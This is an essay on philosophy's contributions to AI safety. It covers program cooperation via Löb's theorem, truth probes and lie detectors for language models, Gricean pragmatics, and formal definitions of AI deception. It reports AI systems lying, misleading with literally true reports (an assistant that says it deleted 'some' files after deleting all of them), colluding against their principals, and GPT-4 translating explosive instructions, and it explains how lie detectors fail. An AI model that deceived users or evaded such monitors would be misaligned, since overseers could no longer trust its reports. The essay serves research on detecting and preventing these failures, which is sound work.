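Program cooperation also uses a tool that philosophers helped to build. Modal logic adds a symbol □ to ordinary logic, and philosophers originally read □φ as "necessarily φ". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues read it as "φ is provable". Löb's theorem then becomes a law of the logic:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Around 1960 Kripke and others worked out how to evaluate such formulas using possible worlds, where □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world accessible from it. For provability, we can number the worlds so that only the earlier ones are accessible from each. FairBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperates at every earlier world. World 1 has no earlier worlds, so two FairBots both cooperate there, and therefore also at world 2 and every later world. Against a program that always defects,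 FairBot cooperates at world 1 but defects from world 2 on, because its opponent defected at world 1. The action a program settles on is the one it actually takes, so a computer can work out the result of any match between programs of this kind without searching for proofs.

Philosophers contributed a convenient method here, but probably not the main result. The proof that two FairBots cooperate needs only Löb's theorem, and mathematicians worked out that □ could stand for provability and which laws it then obeys.

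### What came of it

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) is the most direct continuation of the work on successors. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches results of this sort for agents that maximize expected utility. It considers several versions of updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything.

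Other recent papers mention the earlier results without relying on them much. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Löbian obstacle among the formal limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and describes probabilistic reflection as a partial way around it. It then proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor for a limited time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses the obstacle as related work, but its constructions use an older theorem by Stephen Kleene about programs that refer to their own code.

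Program cooperation has had more follow-up. FairBot as first described may search for a proof forever, so Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is large enough. The paper also shows, rather than assumes, that its proof system satisfies the conditions it needs from Critch's work. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked cooperation of this kind in Lean, with software that writes the proofs for pairs of programs. Nobody knows how large the length limit must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine learning paper, includes the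 FairBot argument in an appendix.

Levine also warns that programs able to read each other's code might cooperate against the people they work for. A better theory of program cooperation could help prevent this or show the programs' designers how to achieve it.

None of these results has demonstrably made a deployed AI system safer, which is a serious objection ten years after *Logical Induction*. The paper expressed the hope that engineers would one day relate practical methods to its ideal algorithm, as they relate some existing methods to Bayesian inference. It also pointed out that Solomonoff's basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics, though that doesn't show that statisticians got it from him. Today's language models don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, so theorems about agents that do so apply to them only by analogy.

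A defender can reply that a result may bear on a safety problem before anyone has built the system that needs it. The Löbian obstacle also gives engineers a reason not to ask for a machine that proves its own methods of proof sound, since that is impossible. This limit matters less for Guaranteed Safe AI than it might seem, because people can check a system from outside using stronger assumptions than the system's own, just as we could see that G was false when the system couldn't. The obstacle would return if a verifier had to approve a replacement for itself that could prove at least as much as it could.

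## Can philosophers' accounts of belief improve tests of what a model believes?

A logical inductor's beliefs are its prices, so anyone can look them up. A language model only produces text, which may not match what the model has learned about the world. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways training can cause a mismatch. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for holding people's attention may learn to write compelling falsehoods. And if human raters reward answers that look true, a model can learn to make errors the raters won't notice. Safety researchers therefore want to find out what a model takes to be true without relying on what it says, which is also the aim of eliciting latent knowledge.

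One way to find out what someone believes is to offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can offer a language model the same bet but can't pay it, and that it might not care about money anyway. But researchers can read and alter any number inside the model, then run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs in the model's internal states. Those states might show, for example, that a model interviewing job applicants based its recommendations on race, even though it gave sensible reasons for them.

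The usual tool is a probe, trained to tell from the activations at one of the model's layers alone whether a statement is true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe normally requires statements that people have already labelled true or false, and people can't label what they don't know. Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), does without labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives each text a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

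consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first penalty comes from the laws of probability, under which the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by giving 0.5 to every text, which the second penalty is meant to prevent. Giving 0.5 to both texts results in penalties of 0 and 0.25, while giving 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other results in penalties of 0 and 0.01.

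The second penalty does not come from the laws of probability, which allow a reasoner to be unsure. If a model were 60 per cent confident that the answer is yes, the probe would still get a smaller penalty for reporting 99 per cent. So even a successful probe could show only which answer the model leans towards.

Before training the probe, the method subtracts the average activation of the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts. Otherwise the probe could meet both conditions just by detecting which word came last. The penalties also don't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. No probe could therefore score below 50 per cent.

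On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average across five models. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Some prompts began with several wrongly answered questions, to encourage the model to go on answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on it stayed about the same (82.1 per cent before and 83.8 after), which suggests that the model still contained information about the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

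### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can be consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues had thought that few features of a model besides truth would be. For example, a probe for the feature "mentions an animal" is consistent if it gives 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text for questions that mention an animal, and does the reverse for all other questions.

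| Question | Mentions an animal? | p(yes) | p(no) | Total penalty | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes (right) |
| Are cats reptiles? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes (wrong) |
| Is Paris in France? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No (wrong) |

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the penalty is as low as possible. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the penalties, shows that any probe can be turned into one that gives any answers you choose, with the same total penalty. For example, if a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", subtracting each number from 1 reverses its answer without changing either penalty.

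The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can compute every such feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They took film reviews that the probes had been classifying well as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. Many of the CCS probes now perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Others didn't, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

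In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the film, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't state her answer to the final question, but almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. Two other methods that don't use labels were still mostly right. It isn't certain that any of these probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the film experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

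They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. An earlier analysis had found the simpler technique about 97 per cent as effective. So the consistency condition, which was borrowed from probability theory to pick out beliefs, probably contributed very little even when CCS worked.

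### Two philosophers and the word "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein had published their own tests five months before Farquhar and colleagues did. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version written for a forum, they describe themselves as "both philosophers, not ML people". The full paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), examines both CCS and probes trained on labelled statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained such probes on statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, and each probe did well when tested on a topic it hadn't seen.

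Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model, and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. The columns below give the layer the probe read.

| Statements tested | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
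| Facts, negated | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Facts, negated, after extra training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Companies, negated, after extra training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

Extra training that included all the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies did little to improve the probes' scores on the negated facts. A probe completely unaffected by "not" would have scored only about 18 per cent on those facts, so the word did affect these probes, but they weren't detecting truth.

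CCS did no better. Its penalties were close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without "not" and 0.04 to statements with it. It was detecting the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to hide. The test differed somewhat from the original, since Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer texts and different kinds of model. The only model they tested that was built like LLaMA was one of their weakest, with an accuracy of about 62 per cent.

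Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data won't fully solve either problem. Training a probe with labels requires statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that scientists accept. We could separate these properties by adding statements such as "We are morally responsible for our choices", but nobody can label those with confidence. The argument has the same form as Goodman's about "green" and "grue", except that the evidence runs out where people stop agreeing rather than at a particular date.

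For CCS, they point out that for any statement *x* and any property P,

Pr(*x* is true and has P) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent as a probe for "true". Checking more of the laws of probability would exclude some of these alternatives, but not enough. Bertrand Russell made a similar objection in 1912 to philosophers who defined truth as coherence. He said that a novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but is false. Language models are trained on many novels, and keeping track of what is true in a story helps them predict what a character will say next.

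### Four conditions for a belief

In a 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief.

1. (Accuracy) It is mostly right about things the model should know.
2. (Coherence) It roughly obeys logic and probability, covers combinations of statements, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
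3. (Uniformity) The same method of reading it works for every subject, from cities to numbers.
4. (Use) The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

The accuracy requirement is a version of Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and the test statements should be similarly obvious. Some philosophers would prefer to require only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, since a model could have learned from misleading text. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy partly because it is much easier to check.

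The use condition rules out many false positives. They illustrate it with a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. His forecasts are accurate and come entirely from what his uncle tells him, but they aren't his uncle's beliefs, because his uncle buys shares based on the original predictions. A probe can likewise be accurate by deriving the truth from information that the model uses differently.

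Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If they push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a similar test in 2023, using questions about whether a statement was true. However, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest person, so how we should expect the model's answer to change depends on what it is trying to do. Davidson's interpreter had the same difficulty separating beliefs from desires, and access to the activations doesn't completely remove it.

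Uniformity is the most doubtful condition. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements can differ between plain statements about cities and their negations, so a model might represent truth in several ways. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds. They argue that if people have to look for the representation separately on each subject, they can't use it to check subjects where they don't know the answers.

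A feature that meets all four conditions may still not represent what the model believes. A feature that tracks what reference books assert would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent and much the same across subjects, and a model that had learned to write like a reference book would use it. To distinguish this feature from belief, researchers would need cases where the model disagrees with the books, and it isn't obvious how they would recognize one.

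In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers makes a more ambitious proposal. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about a model's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and list the model's beliefs, desires and other attitudes as they change over time. For example, the log might show that a model wants to end the conversation and believes its user is a nurse. Extended versions would also record the reasons for each attitude or the mechanism behind it. We have nothing like this for people, but we do have complete access to a model's computation. A truth probe would be a small part of such a system, since it covers only beliefs about the statements someone thought to test. Chalmers presents thought logging as a goal that will be far from easy to reach.

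### How well the best probes do now

Some engineers have used the philosophers' criticisms directly. *Truth is universal* cites Levinstein and Herrmann's result on negation as an example of the failure it tries to fix. It reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detects more complex, realistic lies with 95 per cent. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites Herrmann and Levinstein for its requirement of coherence. It puts a premise before each statement, sometimes affirmed and sometimes negated, and checks whether the probe's verdict changes as it should. It concludes that if the verdicts aren't coherent, the probe hasn't found a belief. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) responds instead to Farquhar and colleagues. It points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts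 in a pair and then treats the next most prominent one as knowledge.

But new tests keep finding new failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. They collected 8,916 answers, had people review them, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. That comparison is fairer because a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character if only the false answers came from the conspiracy theorist. Levinstein and Herrmann had listed "sentence is believed by person X" among the properties that a probe might mistake for truth.

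The most demanding test so far is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. A true-or-false label describes the world, so it can't show what a model believes when the model is wrong or lying. Cooney therefore trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified those beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. He compared four detectors: two probes, one that used the probabilities the model gave to its words, and a judge that read the written reasoning.

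When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked, and they did better on more capable models. Models trained to lie were much harder to catch. A forum post, also called *Did you lie*, reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. For the three detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning, median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted liars to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. The judge, which did read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but partly because the experimenters had used the same reasoning to check what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

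*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a simpler way to establish what a model believes. It counts an answer as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This works for models that are usually honest, but it would miss one that always lied about the same thing. The paper then scores each probe on kinds of lie that weren't in the probe's training data, which is close to testing for uniformity. Models can also mislead people without saying anything false, as *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found in experiments on three models, so even a perfect belief detector would miss some deception.

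### What are these explanations about?

Other philosophers advise engineers on explanation in general. Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing a representation's vehicle (the thing inside the network, such as a direction in its activations) from its content (what that thing represents). Engineers call both "features". The distinction lets us describe the trouble with truth probes more exactly. A probe finds a vehicle, but people disagree about whether its content is "true", "commonly believed" or "what Alice thinks". Settling that would require knowing what gives a vehicle its content, which philosophers still debate.

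Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe what causes what, and are falsifiable. Under this definition, an accurate truth probe wouldn't qualify unless researchers also showed that the direction it reads affects the model's answers. This requirement agrees with the condition of use, but the definition classifies explanations without providing a way to find out which are correct.

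The two papers also seem to disagree about what engineers should look for. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into separate features, and when a researcher asks for more features, one of them often splits into several. Williams and colleagues say this may not be a problem, because a network needn't have a single correct breakdown, and different ones may suit different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a unique ideal explanation, which good explanations should match. No experiment that would decide between these views follows from either one. The first is more useful for detecting lies, because it implies that researchers should judge a breakdown by whether it helps with that task.

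Williams and colleagues mention one formal framework, causal abstraction, which defines precisely when a simple description of an algorithm matches what a network computes. They say philosophers' formal work on causation and explanation partly influenced it.

### Would testing have been enough?

An engineer could reply that probes fail when people test them, and that nobody needs a theory of belief to run a test. A good deal of evidence supports this. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a forum post in December 2022 suggested that CCS might find the beliefs of characters the model was playing, and in early 2023 Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low penalties and high accuracy. Both came before Levinstein and Herrmann's paper. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding too much from the presence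 of information in a network. They cover control tasks, which check how much a probe could learn from meaningless labels, and amnesic probing, which removes information to see whether the model was using it. Language researchers invented both methods before CCS existed, so the condition of use was already partly standard practice.

Engineers may also not need to find beliefs. The forum version of *Did you lie* describes a "weak hope" that a detector could be one tool among many for auditing models, even if it only picks up something correlated with lying. That seems reasonable as long as the correlation holds, but it can disappear quickly, as it did with the trained liars.

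The negation result is better evidence that philosophy contributed. Azaria and Mitchell had tested whether their probes generalized, and the probes passed because the test changed the topic but not the grammar. Levinstein and Herrmann chose negation because formal theories assign beliefs to a whole system of statements, which includes the negation of every statement in it. The engineers who built these probes hadn't thought of adding "not", though another engineer might well have. Levinstein and Herrmann also had practical help from Azaria and Mitchell, who provided their code and data, and from the Center for AI Safety, which let them use its computers.

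The result led researchers to change their tests, so it counts as a contribution under the rule for clearing up confusions. It could easily have come out the other way. The conceptual argument also implied that fixing one failure would leave others, because no set of statements people can label will separate truth from everything that resembles it. The tests on conspiracy theorists and trained liars fit that prediction. The argument also gives researchers a reason to build models whose beliefs they already know, as Cooney did, instead of collecting more statements, though someone who had only watched one probe after another fail might have had the same idea.

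## Do theories of speaker meaning and lying yield usable algorithms?

A detector of false statements can't catch true statements that mislead. Suppose an assistant deletes every file in a folder and reports, "I deleted some of the files." The report is true, because deleting all the files includes deleting some of them, but most people would conclude that the rest were safe. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people reach that conclusion, and psychologists later turned his explanation into an algorithm.

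### Words and speakers

Grice distinguished what words mean from what a speaker means by them. In a 1957 article he proposed that to mean something is, roughly, to intend your audience to believe it partly because they recognize that you intend them to. If you leave a man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him, you haven't told the detective anything, because your plan doesn't depend on his recognizing your intention.

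In lectures from 1967, Grice added that listeners assume speakers are cooperating. He described cooperation in four groups of maxims: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). If a speaker says "I deleted some of the files", the listener takes "some" to convey "not all", because a cooperative speaker who had deleted every file would have said "all". Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

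### Deleting some of the files

In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this reasoning into a probability calculation, now called the rational speech acts model. It also works for instructions. Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Delete some of the files." She wants either all of the files deleted or only some of them, and before she speaks, the assistant considers these equally likely. Her only alternative was to say "Delete all of the files."

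1. (Literal listener) "Some" fits both wishes, so a listener who goes only by the dictionary gives "some but not all" a probability of 1/2. "All" fits only the second wish, which then gets a probability of 1.
2. (Speaker) She chooses her words in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to what she wants. If she wants some files kept, "all" scores 0, so she always says "some". If she wants everything gone, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, so she says "some" a third of the time.
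3. (Pragmatic listener) The assistant hears "some" and compares how likely she was to say it in each case, which is 1 against 1/3. "Some but not all" therefore gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the general equations. They raise the speaker's scores in step 2 to a power β, which is higher for people who choose their words more carefully. With β at 3 instead of 1, the probability of "some but not all" rises from 3/4 to 9/10. This probability also depends on the prior. If nine requests in ten are for deleting everything, hearing "some" with β at 1 only raises it from 1/10 to 1/4.

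The calculation includes two of Grice's maxims. The speaker never says anything literally false, because it would score 0, and she prefers the more informative of two true statements. But someone has to list the alternatives she could have said. If we add "Delete some but not all of the files" to the list, she says plain "some" a third of the time whether or not she wants them all deleted, and the pragmatic listener again gives each meaning a probability of 1/2. Linguists call this the symmetry problem, and a common repair is to penalize longer phrases. Even a probability of 3/4 that she wants to keep some files leaves a one in four chance that she wants them all deleted, and it doesn't identify which files to keep, so a sensible assistant would ask.

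### Teaching a robot

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually assumes that people act as if nobody were trying to learn from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot tries to maximize the person's reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it brings her coffee rather than getting coffee for itself.

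In their main example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she will make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects two staples from anyone who prefers staples will infer only that θ is below 1/2. It will act on the average, 1/4, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

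Her choice works rather like an utterance, since the robot learns more from it if she chose it for the robot to interpret. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't cite Grice; they relate the game to robotics and to the economics of employers and employees. They prove that any such game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, and that the best strategies depend only on the current situation and the robot's beliefs about the reward. They also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen rewards for each condition. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward.

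These planning problems are still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exponentially faster method that doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. Teaching also appeared in the method's solutions to larger problems.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) makes the connection to language explicit by comparing the robot to a pragmatic listener. In a simulated kitchen, a cook wants soup, but her robot believes she wants salad. At one point she waits when she could have added spinach. The robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A robot that interprets the same actions literally fails to infer this.

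With four possible recipes and a cook who makes few mistakes (β = 5), the pragmatic pair made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the cook was much more erratic (β = 1), the rates fell to 29 and 24 per cent. The cooks were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed.

The pair can also settle on an odd convention. If the cook knows that the robot fetches the red object when she presses a blue button, she should press blue when she wants red. Fisac and colleagues, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, note that people tend to choose the more obvious convention. David Lewis used Schelling's idea in 1969 to explain how words get their conventional meanings.

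### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues tested a similar idea with real people, who advised imaginary tourists on picking mushrooms. An adviser could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red one, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth −2. If a tourist will visit *H* patches, the value of a piece of advice is

(1/*H*) × reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/*H*) × average reward in later patches.

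Instructions are best when there is only one patch. Descriptions do better as *H* grows, because a tourist can apply them to mushrooms the adviser has never seen.

Ninety-nine people gave 2,772 pieces of advice and mostly chose instructions for one patch and descriptions for two or four. A literal listener that learned from this advice earned an average of 0.79 in later patches. A pragmatic listener that inferred the adviser's values and how far ahead she was thinking earned 0.94. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91.

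Sumers and colleagues replaced Grice's informative speaker with one who says whatever earns the listener the most. Such a speaker should exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. But people regularly chose the true description even though it earned the listener less, which counts in favour of Grice's maxim of quality. Sumers and colleagues propose a speaker who aims both to be truthful and to increase the listener's earnings.

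### People who aren't teaching

A pragmatic robot may wrongly assume that someone is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker takes either route equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it's safe. With equal priors, a literal robot, which assumes she is an ordinary walker, gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/3 when it sees her on the pavement. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, gives it 0, which is far too confident if she was only going for a walk.

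Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse mistake in any game where both players receive the same payoff. If *U* is that payoff, then

*U*(teacher, pragmatic robot) ≥ *U*(teacher, literal robot) ≥ *U*(ordinary person, literal robot) ≥ *U*(ordinary person, pragmatic robot).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person does.

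They then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved around a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of them knew that a learner would see what they did. The literal robot guessed the dangerous tiles slightly more accurately even when people were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be partly because the teacher model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people who were supposed to be teaching. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan prove that a better model for predicting actions can be a worse one for inferring goals.

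Sumers and colleagues' best listener reduces this risk by inferring what kind of adviser it has. Some later work used ordinary English. In 2022 Jessy Lin and colleagues studied flight booking, where a customer's request for a particular flight is also evidence about which flights they would like in future.

Chatbots mostly learn their pragmatic skills from enormous amounts of text in which people use "some" to convey "not all", so nobody has to program the three steps. When developers train them on people's comparisons of answers, the usual formula is literal in Milli and Dragan's sense, because it assumes that raters choose the answer they think is better, not the one that would teach the model most. Milli and Dragan's ranking suggests that the literal assumption is safer, at least if the raters want what the developers want.

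### Deception in a causal game

An assistant that deleted all of the files but reports deleting "some" exploits the listener's inference that others remain. It hasn't lied by the traditional definition, which the survey *AI Deception* (2023) summarizes as saying something you believe is false in order to make the listener believe it. Deception is broader, and one standard definition is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself.

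In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues translated this definition into causal games, which are causal models in which several players choose actions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the formal definition, under which a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold.

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
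2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S doesn't believe it.

Belief and intention are both defined only in terms of behaviour. A player believes a proposition if she acts as though she had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if she had observed that it was false. She intends an outcome if she would be content to follow another policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

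In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat. It gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The enemy sees the army's choice and wants to attack only if the army is weak.

The army's best policy is always to defend, and the enemy's is to attack only if the army retreats. A weak army gets 2 points for defending and would get 1 for retreating. The enemy doesn't attack, but would have if it had seen that the army was weak, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The army doesn't believe that it is strong. All three conditions hold, so a weak army that defends is deceiving the enemy.

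Sahbane and colleagues wrote an algorithm that checks these conditions in every possible state of a game. They used it as a "shield" during training, so that the learner adopts a higher-reward policy only if it passes the check. They compared this with cutting the causal link between the signaller's action and the target's decision, so that the signaller gains nothing by misleading anyone.

In the army game, both methods led to the best honest policy, while an unrestricted learner deceived. In a second game, the signaller could earn points only by telling the target something useful, though it sometimes had an incentive to lie. Cutting the link left it with nothing to learn from, but the shield again led to the best honest policy. These are toy games with one round and a target whose strategy never changes. The check also examines every state, and a game with 40 independent yes-or-no facts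 would have about a trillion.

The definition requires only that S doesn't believe the proposition, so a salesman who has no idea whether a car has been in a crash can deceive a buyer by saying that it hasn't. Some philosophers would require him to believe that it has. The definition also requires the deception to succeed. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) criticizes an earlier definition for leaving this out. The criticism is reasonable given what "deceive" means, but a safety team would also want to know about failed attempts.

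### What did the system intend?

Intention is the hardest of the three conditions to apply. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed it further using philosophers' examples. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Formally, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

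expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with those outcomes fixed as they are under π,

and no smaller set would do. They allow for sets because someone may give to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

One theorem shows that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This explains why cutting a link in the chain can prevent the intention. Another theorem shows that an observer can identify an agent's intentions from behaviour alone, by fixing outcomes and watching whether the agent changes its policy. The proof assumes that the agent would respond optimally to every such change, which no real system does.

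The test gives a sensible result for the coin game. When experimenters put the coin right in front of the original agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it didn't intend to get the coin.

The results for GPT-4 are harder to interpret. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance there. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

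A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request sound dangerous. Fixing an outcome in a causal model changes only that outcome and its effects, but telling a language model about the outcome also gives it evidence about why the user mentioned it, the kind of evidence Grice thought listeners use to work out what a speaker means.

### Does the definition change the verdict?

People who test models for deception define it in many ways, and sometimes not at all. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that seven of 18 papers they had reviewed on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that intent is hard to establish because models readily play roles, and because a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it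 believes. One workaround it considers is to look for statements the model believes are untrue, without trying to show that it intends to deceive.

Two benchmarks show the main alternatives. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts a message as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task or the agent's work, judged against the record of what the agent did. This label does not imply intent. *DecepEval* (2026) requires that the agent misrepresent the situation in pursuit of its objectives. Applying these two definitions and the one for causal games to three invented cases would probably give the following verdicts.

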